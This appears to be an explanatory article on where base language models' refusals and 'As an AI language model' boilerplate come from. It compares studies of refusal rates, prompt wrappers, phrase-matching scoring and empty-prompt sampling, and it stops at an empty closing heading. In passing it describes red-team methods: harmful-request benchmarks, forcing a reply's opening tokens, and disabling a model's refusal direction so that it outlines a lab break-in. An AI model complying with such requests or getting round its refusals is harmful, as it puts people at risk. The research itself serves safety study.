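# Refusals and "As an AI language model" boilerplate in the outputs of base models

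## What a base model is and what counts as assistant text in its output

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to be a chat assistant. Pretraining teaches the model only to predict how a text continues, using text that comes mostly from the web. Although this task doesn't require caution or politeness, many recent base models decline harmful requests, attach moral warnings to their answers or introduce themselves as AI language models. People associate these habits with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, but where base models get them is a matter of dispute. The question is hard to resolve partly because developers no longer use "base model" in one fixed sense, and partly because people call several quite different outputs refusals.

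### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the developer runs it over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The program can either always pick the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. This choice affects refusal counts, because a refusal whose first token is only the second most likely will never appear under greedy decoding but may appear often under random draws.

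The opening of a reply carries a lot of weight, since everything after it depends on it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a reply to a prompt *x* into two factors:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here *c* is the first few tokens of the reply and *y* is the rest. A model may be unlikely to begin with "I'm sorry" but very likely to refuse once it has. Olmo 3 7B, a base model, tended to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones when its replies were forced to start with those words. It was more likely to comply when they were forced to start with "Okay,".

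### Where developers cut the "base" checkpoint

Pretraining in the narrow sense uses by far the most data. Mid-training, or annealing, comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls and the developer gives selected data more weight. That data often includes instruction data, meaning requests followed by suitable answers. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that making even 1% of the training samples instruction data can noticeably reduce the instruction tuning a model needs later. It also notes that developers use "mid-training" inconsistently, some for adding multilingual text and long documents, others for the falling learning rate and the new mix of data.

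Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on dialogues, preferences and rewards. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict the rankings and tuned its base model, GPT-3, to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. The procedure used less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

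Developers draw the line between a base model and later versions at different points in training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its Olmo models, so anyone can see what the base models were trained on. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion of training on long documents. Their base checkpoint comes after all three stages. They deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning in the mid-training mix. A mix with this material averaged 50.7 on their base-model benchmarks, compared with 48.8 for an equal amount of data without it.

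Their trials also show that a model can directly reproduce text from mid-training. In one trial, the instruction data still contained the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The resulting model kept producing those markers, and its score on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. So they removed the markers and separated requests from answers with plain line breaks. The finished base model is therefore unlikely to produce chat markers, even though it was trained on instruction data.

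Hugging Face applies the label "base" at an earlier stage of training for its small open model SmolLM3. The model's download page, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B Base*, uses "base" for the checkpoint after 11.2 trillion tokens of pretraining and counts a later round of mid-training on reasoning text as post-training. But the launch post, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), lists instruction and reasoning datasets in the last phase of pretraining, while the learning rate decays, so that phase is effectively mid-training. Even the order of the stages varies. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 had its long-document training before mid-training, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 had it after, and GLM 4.5 had it only after the first round of assistant training. A user can infer little from the label "base" except that the developer has not yet done what it calls post-training.

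### Bare requests and prompt wrappers

A request with nothing around it could come from many kinds of document. An answer would follow it on a homework-help page, another question would follow it in a list of exam questions, and a new character's line might follow it in a novel. When GPT-3 was given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the continuation OpenAI published was a list of further requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3 was guessing at the pattern of a random webpage (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). A base model can also continue a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuing one about a woman who wants a reference from a former colleague, unaware that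 he is after the same job.

Experimenters usually want a reply, so they put a prompt wrapper around the request. The wrapper can be just the label "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it, or it can be the chat template that the developer designed for the finished assistant. The model still predicts text, but the text is now a dialogue with an assistant, so the most likely continuation is what an assistant would write. Marks and colleagues mention an early, more elaborate wrapper that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the real request.

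Whether a test works can depend on the wrapper. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models, using a different wrapper for each model. Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked with its chat version's template unchanged, which surprised them. Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until they replaced the template's label "model" with "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1 7B, they kept the user and assistant labels but dropped the chat version's introductory sentences about a helpful and polite AI assistant, because those would have given the base model that role. A refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, therefore describes a model and a wrapper together. The three models refused about half the requests on average, but Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact figures because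 small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

### Four kinds of output, and one confusing case

Suppose the wrapped request is "How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing?" A base model might give any of these invented continuations:

| Output | Possible continuation | Declines? | Presents itself as an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "No. I'm not helping you with that." | Yes | No |
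| Moralizing disclaimer | "A diary is private, and she may never trust you again. If you must, wait until she is out and put it back exactly as it lay." | No | No |
| "As an AI language model" formula | "As an AI language model, I don't have a sister. Most people would wait until she is out." | No | Yes |
| Claim to be a named product | "I'm ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. Wait until she is out." | No | Yes, and a particular one |
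| Incompetent refusal | "I don't understand the question." | Yes | No |

Chat assistants often combine several of these in one sentence, as in "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I can't help you invade someone's privacy", which is probably why people group them together. I separate them here because they point to different origins. A refusal is any output that declines, whatever its wording, and a person could have written the one in the table at any time. "As an AI language model" is assistant boilerplate, a stock phrase of chat assistants, as is "I don't have personal opinions". A claim to be ChatGPT is a narrower category, and if a model from another company makes it, the name must have come from the training data or the prompt.

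Kissane and colleagues coined the term "incompetent refusal" for outputs that decline by claiming not to understand or not to be able to help, without giving a moral reason. These outputs are confusing because they count towards a refusal rate but may have nothing to do with whether the request is harmful. One way to check is to see whether the model gives them just as often to harmless requests.

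Scoring methods make the categories even less distinct. Kissane and colleagues counted a completion as a refusal if it started with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". That rule counts the formula in the table as a refusal, even though advice follows it, and may well miss the blunt "No". They expected to miss some refusals and read completions by hand as a check. Other researchers use a judge model, a second language model that reads the whole reply and decides whether it declines. Wang and colleagues had their judge decide separately whether the reply contained harmful content.

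### Four explanations and what each predicts

The proposed explanations can all be true at once. ChatGPT's release date helps to distinguish them, because web text from before 30 November 2022 cannot contain ChatGPT's outputs. The relevant date for each model is when the developer collected its data. LLaMA 1, for instance, came out in 2023, but its web text dates from before that November. Some assistant-like text could have reached the web before ChatGPT, because by January 2022 OpenAI's customers had been using test versions of InstructGPT for more than a year. That text is unlikely to have included many polished refusals, since OpenAI was then still calling reliable refusal an open research problem.

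Web contamination means chatbot outputs that enter the training data because somebody posted them online, not because the developer chose them. People paste ChatGPT's answers into forums and articles, a crawler collects the pages, and the next base model learns that a request to an assistant is often followed by an apology and a paragraph of explanation. If this is the main cause, models trained on newer data should produce the phrase "As an AI language model" and the name ChatGPT, while models trained on older data should produce neither. The newer models' refusals should also sound like ChatGPT's.

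A developer may also add such text on purpose. Instruction data introduces the assistant format and, if a chatbot wrote the answers, perhaps the chatbot's stock phrases too, whether or not the developer wanted them. Deliberate safety data consists of refusals or safety explanations that the developer writes or generates for training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes one such dataset, RefuseWeb. Language models generated it by turning web texts with high harmfulness scores into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant explains what is wrong with the request. If additions of this kind are the cause, a model's behavior should depend more on what its developer added than on how recent its data is. Two models with equally recent data could then behave differently, and refusals should increase sharply between the checkpoint before the addition and the one after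 it. A model from before ChatGPT should refuse only if its developer had already added refusals to the training data.

Safety filtering, the removal of harmful text from pretraining data, can raise the share of refusals without adding any. Suppose that in raw web text, 90 requests for something dangerous are fulfilled and 10 are refused. If a filter deletes 80 of the 90 fulfilled requests, 10 of each remain, and the share of refusals rises from 10% to 50%. Filtering should therefore raise refusals whatever the date of the data, but it cannot add "As an AI language model" to a corpus that doesn't already contain it. One commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* proposed filtering as the main reason for Gemma 2's refusals, then withdrew the comment after thinking about LLaMA 1, which also refuses. The commenter still thought it plausible that filtering explains much of why newer models refuse more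 eloquently.

The remaining possible source is ordinary human refusals, which appeared in letters, forum threads and novels long before chatbots existed. Another commenter on the post was not surprised that a model would predict refusals from an assistant, since assistants do refuse instructions, especially harmful ones. A third added that a "henchman" would probably be a lot less scrupulous. If human refusals are the source, refusals should appear both before and after November 2022, sound blunt rather than corporate, and change with the label in the wrapper. Kissane and colleagues describe LLaMA 1's refusals as short and blunt, which fits this explanation.

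A refusal from a model that predates ChatGPT shows that a model can refuse without training on ChatGPT's text, but not how much that text contributes to refusals in newer models. The phrase "As an AI language model" and the product name are better evidence of a chatbot source, because filtering and old human refusals are unlikely sources of either. But they don't show whether the chatbot text was collected incidentally from the web or came in a dataset that the developer chose.

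### Why the origin matters

Researchers usually study the effect of post-training by comparing a chat model with its base model and attributing the difference to post-training. Kissane and colleagues had shared the common assumption that models learn to refuse during post-training, but they concluded that post-training often only strengthens a capability the base model already has. Part of their evidence concerns a refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and affects whether the model refuses. They computed it by taking the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In a parallel result on reasoning, Wang and colleagues found that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's reply could recover much of the gain apparently due to reinforcement learning. They traced the effect of such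 openings to training data, especially mid-training data.

A base model may refuse almost as often as its chat version because the developer added assistant dialogues one stage earlier, so a similar refusal rate does not show that refusal comes naturally from training on web text. After publishing, Kissane and colleagues learned from a comment that the data behind newer base models might be filtered or partly synthetic, and they added this to their limitations. Outsiders cannot check this for most open-weight models because the developers do not disclose the data. Ettinger and colleagues make the same complaint about research on reinforcement learning, where the leading open work starts from models whose pretraining and mid-training data nobody outside the company has seen.

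## Refusal rates of recent base checkpoints

The claim that base models refuse about half of all harmful requests comes from *Base LLMs refuse too*, a small experiment published by Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda in September 2024. They used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public set covering ten kinds of misuse, including malware, fraud, disinformation and harassment. They generated replies with greedy decoding and scored them by their opening phrases. For comparison, they also ran the chat version of each model and tried harmless requests from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions.

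On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The chat models refused 90% and 3%.

The three base models were Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, the last of which predates ChatGPT. Kissane and colleagues chart each model's refusal rate but give only the average, 48%, as a number. They also mention that LLaMA 1 refused about half the requests, which means the two newer models averaged about 47%, although their individual rates could be far apart.

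The refusals differed more clearly in wording than in number. Many of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals read like those of a chat model, while LLaMA 1's were short and blunt. The refusal rate doesn't capture this difference. Because the phrase list included "As an AI", the 48% figure combines refusals with and without assistant boilerplate, and it doesn't show how often Qwen or Gemma used that boilerplate.

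### Harmful replies from Llama 2 and Gemma

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., June 2024) reports rates of harmful replies, not refusals, for the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Each model received 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harmful use. GPT-4 Turbo scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Base Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for their chat versions.

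That leaves 31.4% of Llama 2's replies and 14.6% of Gemma's. These figures are closer to an upper limit on the refusals that withheld the harmful content than to refusal rates, because they also include vague answers, wrong answers, repetitions of the request and text about something else. Kissane and colleagues later added a note to their post acknowledging that Qi and colleagues had been first to show that base models refuse. They based their statement that these two models refused on correspondence with the author, since the percentages alone can't establish it.

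The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret. According to the same note, Llama 2's knowledge ends in September 2022 and Gemma's in 2023, so Llama 2 could not have seen ChatGPT's text, yet it gave fewer harmful replies. If most of the other replies were refusals, this would count against web contamination as the main cause. But a model that writes worse answers would also get fewer 5s, so Llama 2 may just have been less able to write harmful replies.

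When Qi and colleagues then forced the base models to begin with the refusal "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma, about as low as for the chat versions without a forced opening. In terms of Wang and colleagues' two factors, the base models were fairly unlikely to begin a refusal but very likely to continue one. Qi and colleagues find this natural, because in ordinary language help does not usually follow a sentence that declines to give it.

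### Newer checkpoints

More recent measurements are scarce, and the rates vary widely. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base checkpoints. Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of them, Llama-3.1-8B refused 47.5%, and Ministral-3-8B refused 29.5%.

| Base checkpoint | Measured by | Harmful requests | Base version refused | Chat version refused |
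|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | Kissane and colleagues | 100 | 48% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | Qi and colleagues | 330 | at most about 31% | at most 100% |
| Gemma 7B | Qi and colleagues | 330 | at most about 15% | at most about 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Peng and colleagues | 200 | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Peng and colleagues | 200 | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Peng and colleagues | 200 | 97.5% | 100% |

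Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 are the same size and were given the same requests. Ministral 3 came out more than a year later, when the web contained much more chatbot text, yet its refusal rate was 18 percentage points lower. If web contamination alone set the refusal rate, Ministral 3 should have refused more often. The result fits better with the idea that developers' choices of data matter more than the data's date, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

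In these measurements, chat models refuse more than base models from the same family, but a chat model can refuse less than a base model from another family. *Refuse without Refusal*, a 2026 study of how the wording of safety training affects false refusals, found that the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Its refusal rate was therefore at most 30%, far below that of the base version of Qwen3.5. The difference is probably too large to come from the choice of requests alone.

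### How much chance there is in the numbers

With 100 requests, chance alone can shift a refusal rate noticeably. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, whose scoring method Kissane and colleagues adapted, drew error bars on their charts using the usual formula for a proportion:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the observed refusal rate, *n* is the number of requests, and SE is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the rate over unlimited similar requests. If a model refuses 48 of 100 requests, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's underlying rate could be anywhere from 38% to 58%.

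This error comes from the choice of requests, since a different 100 of the same kind would include more or fewer that the model declines. Randomness in the model doesn't contribute, because under greedy decoding the same model gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. Repeating the experiment with the same requests would give 48% again.

Averaging over three models reduces the standard error less than tripling the number of requests would, because all three models faced the same 100 requests, and a request that one model refuses is probably more likely than most to be refused by another. If so, the standard error of the average is between 2.9 points, the value for 300 independent replies, and 5 points. It may be somewhat larger still, because requests within each of JailbreakBench's ten categories resemble each other and carry less information than the same number of unrelated requests.

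The main contrast, between 48% and 3%, is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the averages came from a single model and 100 requests of each kind, the gap would be more than eight times its standard error. Chance is also a poor explanation for the 18-point gap between Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3. With 200 requests, their standard errors are 3.5 and 3.2 points, and the gap is nearly four times its own standard error of about 4.8 points. The samples are too small for finer comparisons. Llama 3.1's 47.5% is close to the 48% of 2024, but the two figures come from different requests, and each could easily move by several points.

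Published error margins don't always reflect the uncertainty from testing a limited number of instructions. Qi and colleagues report that 68.6% of base Llama 2's responses were harmful, plus or minus 0.8 points, whereas the standard error for 330 instructions is 2.6 points. They sampled tokens at random, so the smaller margin presumably measures variation between repeated runs on the same instructions.

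### What the scoring counts

Phrase matching works well for detecting refusals in chat models because post-training makes their refusals uniform. Qi and colleagues report that on HEx-PHI, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7% with "I am unable". Base models have learned from the many ways people refuse each other, including "Why on earth would you want that?" and "No way", neither of which begins with a phrase from the usual lists.

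The method also counts some replies as refusals when they are not, such as one that begins "I cannot stress enough how important good gloves are" and goes on to explain a burglary, or one that repeats "I'm sorry" until it runs out of space. Arditi and colleagues looked for their twelve phrases anywhere in the reply, so their rule could count a character's apology halfway through a base model's story as a refusal. Kissane and colleagues looked only at the beginning, which avoids that problem but misses a refusal that comes after an introductory sentence.

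A longer list fixes some errors but introduces others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which compares the internals of base and chat models, adds openings such as "I will not", "I am not" and "I don't". These should catch more of the blunt refusals that base models produce, but they also catch "I don't know" and "I am not sure what you mean", which are incompetent refusals at best. Typography can matter too. A list that contains "can't" with a straight apostrophe will miss the same word with a curly one, so *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) converted different kinds of apostrophe to one form for one of its evaluations.

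A rough calculation shows how much such errors could change the 48%. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the phrases catch and *f* the share of other replies that they wrongly count. The observed rate is then

observed = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Only 3% of the replies to the harmless requests matched a phrase, so at most 3% matched wrongly, which gives an idea of *f*. With *f* at 3%, the true rate would be 46% if the list catches every refusal and 58% if it catches only 80% of them. On these assumptions the 48% is more likely to be too low than too high, and testing more requests would not correct the error.

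The weak point is the assumption that wrong matches are equally common after harmful and harmless requests. Refusals that come from inability are probably more common after harmful ones. Most people can write a short poem but very few can build a bomb, so even someone with no moral objection is more likely to answer the second request with "I can't, I don't know how." In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of its authors said their best guess was that base models refuse so much because people very often write online that they can't help and don't know how. Such replies would count as refusals and would be far more frequent after harmful requests, even if the model hadn't treated those requests as wrong.

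A judge model avoids some of these errors, but harmfulness and refusal have to be judged separately. Arditi and colleagues give two examples from chat models whose refusals they had disabled. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid, which is neither a refusal nor dangerous. Another opened with "As an AI language model" and declined to write a script for breaking into a laboratory, but then outlined how one might do it. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusal by phrases and harmfulness with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize harmful content.

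In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a refusal decision and a Llama Guard label conflicted on 10.6% of fine-tuned models' replies to harmful requests (9,653 of 91,090). Base models go off topic more often, so the two probably conflict on a larger share of their replies.

Greedy decoding also distorts refusal rates, because it always picks the most likely token, even when another is almost as likely. Suppose a model's refusals all begin with one token and its helpful answers with another, and on every request the refusal token has a probability of 45% and the helpful one 55%. Greedy decoding gives a refusal rate of 0%. If training raises the probability of refusal by ten points, to 55%, the rate becomes 100%. The effect is smaller in practice because real requests vary, but two base models with very different greedy refusal rates may still have fairly similar probabilities of refusing.

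One could measure the probabilities directly. To save computing time, Arditi and colleagues estimated the chance of a refusal without generating any text, by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens that typically begin one:

P(refusal) = Σ p(t), summed over the refusal tokens t

For Gemma's chat versions, the single token "I" was enough to identify a refusal, because their refusals began with "I cannot" and their helpful answers generally began with something else. This shortcut won't carry over to base models unchanged, because a base model may also begin with "I" when it tells an anecdote or answers a harmful request in the first person. An experimenter would have to sample many complete replies to each request and score them all.

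### Why "base models do not refuse" could also be right

Arditi and colleagues state that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". The prompt format explains why this seems to contradict the post by Kissane and colleagues, even though Neel Nanda is an author of both. Arditi and colleagues gave their base models only the request and a line break, with no "User:" before it and no "Assistant:" after it. They note that a base model given a question this way is likely to continue with another question.

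A model that responds to a request by continuing a list of questions neither refuses nor complies. When "Assistant:" follows the request, declining becomes one of the plausible replies, so both statements can be true of the same checkpoint. The earlier statement was background rather than a measured rate, because Arditi and colleagues recorded the base models' internal activations at the end of the request and did not count their replies.

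Wrappers also differ between experiments, and researchers tend to choose them by their results. Kissane and colleagues altered Gemma 2's template because the original did not work. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* uses the same altered template for Gemma 2 9B and plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels for Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to give the best output. This is a reasonable way to get scorable replies, but it may raise the refusal rates, because a wrapper that makes a base model answer more like an assistant probably makes it refuse more like one too.

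When Kissane and colleagues placed an introduction about a helpful and polite AI assistant before the dialogue, the refusal rate of Pythia 12B, an older model, rose from 13% to 100%, though many of the refusals were incompetent. In their main experiment, they used this introduction with Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, but not with LLaMA 1 itself, so part of the gap in their refusal rates may come from the prompt. The Qwen 1.5 comparison is cleaner because the base and chat versions had the same template.

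Newer base models may depend less on the exact prompt format. One commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* observed that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, reliably follows both the older chat template and plain labels, and attributed this to instruction data in its pretraining. This would make its refusal rate easier to measure, but also make it less like what people usually mean by a base model.

### Why the rates do not form a ranking

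No two teams in the table used the same set of requests, and the mix of requests can change a refusal rate as much as a change of model. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests about violence and 20% of requests for risky expert advice. Its refusal rate would be 50% on an even mix of the two and 74% on a set that is 90% violence. JailbreakBench's ten categories include expert advice and government decision-making, and a person writing online would have less reason to refuse many of those requests than a request for help with an assault.

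*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for chat models in biology. It has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes, from benign through borderline to dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). It also includes another 15 prompts that every model should refuse, to check that a model can refuse at all. A similar design would help with base models because it could separate a reaction to danger from a general tendency to produce "I can't".

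Refusal rates are also hard to compare because base models produce many replies that neither refuse nor comply. Suppose model A refuses 30 of 100 requests, complies with 30 and writes nonsense for the other 40, while model B refuses 45 and complies with 55. A plain refusal rate, which counts nonsense the same as compliance, is higher for B, at 45% against 30%. Excluding the nonsense raises A's rate to 50%, above B's 45%.

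## Assistant text that base checkpoints produce without a harmful request

A harmful request can lead a base model to produce a refusal, and the label "Assistant:" can lead it to write like a chatbot. Experimenters can test whether chatbot text appears without either by asking an ordinary question or giving no prompt at all. Few people have tried this, and mostly informally. Their results suggest that recent base models usually don't write like chatbots in these tests, but readily imitate ChatGPT when the prompt calls for a chatbot.

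### Sampling from an empty prompt

An empty prompt usually contains just a special token that marks the beginning of a text. The model supplies everything after it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Pretraining pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data. If 1 in 200 training documents were a chat in which an assistant calls itself an AI, about 1 in 200 texts drawn at random from a good model should be such a chat too. Random sampling is therefore an attractive way to estimate what is in training data that developers keep secret. It works best for short texts, because the model's mistakes accumulate as it writes and the text gradually becomes less like anything in the training data.

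Detecting such chats also takes many samples. If 1 in 200 texts contains one, the chance of seeing none in 100 random texts is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. An experimenter would need about 600 texts to bring that chance down to 5%.

Greedy decoding gives only one text per model, which may not be typical. If 3% of training documents begin with "Question" and every other opening word is rarer, greedy decoding will start with "Question" every time, even though 97% of documents start differently. Drawing at random from only the few most likely tokens causes a milder form of the same problem. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), that method yields only texts that are likely from beginning to end, and it often produces similar ones.

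The remedy proposed there is a higher temperature. The temperature *T* is a number by which the program divides the model's raw scores *z* before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature *T* above 1 causes unlikely tokens to be sampled more often. A high temperature would also make the model depart from a memorized passage partway through, so the temperature starts high and falls as the text goes on. This produces more varied openings, but the share of each kind of text no longer matches its share in the training data, so *T* has to stay at 1 when estimating shares.

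### What several open models wrote in May 2024

In May 2024 a researcher looked at the most likely text that each of several open models produced from an empty prompt.

| Model | Most likely text |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | A multiple-choice arithmetic question, with its answer |
| Llama 2 | A tagged programming question about a checkbox on a web page |
| phi-3 | A question about a text-editing command, with a chatbot-style answer |
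| OLMo 1.7 | A programming question about using a variable from another file |
| Mistral 7B | A list of the ten best things to do in Tulsa, Oklahoma |
| Gemma | The beginning-of-text token, over and over |
| JetMoE | The opening lines of a program in C |

None of these outputs contained a refusal or a statement that its author was an AI. Phi-3's output was the closest to assistant text because it explained the command in the helpful tone of ChatGPT. But Microsoft released phi-3 only in instruction-tuned versions, so its output isn't evidence about a base checkpoint.

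The researcher wanted to know which developers had put instruction data into pretraining. Llama 3's arithmetic question looked like a sign of such data, since questions like it are rare on ordinary web pages. It isn't a sign of chatbot text, though, because it repeatedly defines one variable in terms of another. That looks like the output of a simple question-generating program, and such programs existed long before ChatGPT. OLMo 1.7's developers had openly annealed the model on Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The model's programming question is consistent with Flan, but could equally have come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

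The test can miss training on instruction data. JetMoE's developers had also described an annealing phase with instruction data, but the model's most likely text was ordinary code. Even OpenHermes, a version of Mistral tuned on a large set of instructions, produced an article on building a birdhouse. The absence of "As an AI language model" from a base model's single most likely text is therefore very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on such data. The researcher considered the test a low-effort first look and suggested drawing many texts at increasing temperatures instead.

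Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind, but not on base models. They collected 256,000 texts from 16 models, using short openings such as "Actually," and no chat template. The models they list are all instruction-tuned, reasoning or hybrid versions, so the results are a useful comparison, showing what finished assistants write when nothing marks the text as a chat. Llama's most common category was literature, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

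Chatbot-style text appeared mainly when the output became repetitive. Kwon and Zou found phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know" in 27.8% of Qwen's repetitive outputs and 14.6% of Llama's, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. One DeepSeek output reproduced a file format for shared ChatGPT conversations, with a math question labeled "human" and its solution labeled "gpt". Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorized a training example or made one up in the same style.

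Their design would work well for base checkpoints. They drew 16,000 texts from each model. If none of 16,000 random texts from a base model contained an AI disclaimer, the true share would almost certainly be below 1 in 5,000.

### A small base model under five framings

The most systematic evidence on base models comes from ordinary questions instead of empty prompts. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested OLMo 2 1B, a base model with about one billion parameters whose training data is likely to include some chatbot transcripts. She used ten questions about the model itself, such as whether it is conscious, has feelings or remembers previous conversations, and put each into five framings:

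- The plain framing placed the question between "Q:" and "A:".
- The story framing introduced a chatbot in a story, reported that someone had asked it the question, and left its answer open.
- The quotation framing gave a statement such as "I am conscious" and left the model to complete what had generated it.
- The third-person framing mentioned that someone had asked a model the question, and left open what the model did.
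- The negated framing told the model that it was a system with no inner life and then asked the question.

None of these framings contains a harmful request, and most don't require the model to follow an instruction. Šekrst drew 25 continuations of up to 60 tokens for each combination, at a temperature of 0.8. That makes 1,250 continuations for each of 32 checkpoints saved during training, or 40,000 in total.

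Only 765 of the 40,000 continuations (1.9%) contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and 74% of those came from the story framing. Each framing had 8,000 continuations, so about 7% of the stories contained such a statement. Šekrst gives a rate of 0.8% for the plain question, which amounts to about 64 statements if it is a share of the plain-question continuations, as the wording suggests.

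By contrast, 29% of all continuations mentioned an AI in the third person, with phrases like "the chatbot replied". That figure is high partly because two of the framings already mention a chatbot or a model. Still, there were about 15 continuations about an AI for every one written in an AI's voice. Šekrst concludes that this model can portray a chatbot but doesn't write as one by default. Its answers to plain questions usually come from an unspecified speaker. At the end of the main pretraining stage, 41% of these answers contained a denial, such as "no" or "I don't", and 30% contained an assertion, but hardly any mentioned being a machine.

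The first-person statements appeared early in training. There were none after one billion tokens, but they were present by 147 billion and then varied between 6 and 45 per 1,250 continuations, with no upward trend. One would expect this if the mix of documents stayed much the same throughout the run, whereas the number should have kept rising if the model were gradually learning that it is an AI.

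The count of 765 probably overstates how many continuations contain ChatGPT's boilerplate, because Šekrst's search pattern also accepted statements like "I am just a machine" and "I am a computer program". Such statements could come from science fiction written long before ChatGPT.

Šekrst also tested the formula by giving the model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and comparing the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main stage, "access" received 96% of the probability shared among the six, and "feelings" received 0.1%. Eight checkpoints from the later mid-training stage gave nearly the same result. She attributes this to ordinary English, in which people write "I don't have access" far more often than "I don't have feelings". Pythia, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also gave "access" a much higher probability than the other words, which supports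 her explanation.

However, this test could understate what the model had learned about chatbots. ChatGPT often wrote that it didn't have access to current information, so "access" is also a good continuation of the formula. The six words also left out "personal", the next word in "I don't have personal opinions". A low probability for "feelings" shows that the model hadn't learned one version of the formula, but it might have learned others.

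Šekrst warns that findings from small models may not hold for large ones, and the model she tested, with one billion parameters, is tiny by current standards. She also prompted the base model with the labels "Q:" and "A:", which people used in interviews and FAQs long before chatbots. The label "Assistant:" might well have produced more first-person AI statements from the same checkpoint.

There is some evidence that a larger and newer base model also doesn't write as an assistant when the prompt doesn't suggest that role. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows outputs from the base version of Ministral 3 8B, which Mistral released in December 2025. Given only a request to list three causes of World War I, the model continued with a page from a homework-help site, complete with user numbers and timestamps from 2013, and didn't address the reader or offer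 help. This was one of four prompts, each run three times at a temperature of 0.1, so the result can't establish how often the model behaves this way.

Yet the same base model refused some of Peng and colleagues' harmful requests, so a model can evidently refuse without treating every piece of text as a message to an assistant. Inferring the contents of a corpus from one output would also be misleading. A reader who saw only the homework page might conclude that the model had learned nothing about chatbots.

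### DeepSeek-V3.1-Base as a fluent chatbot

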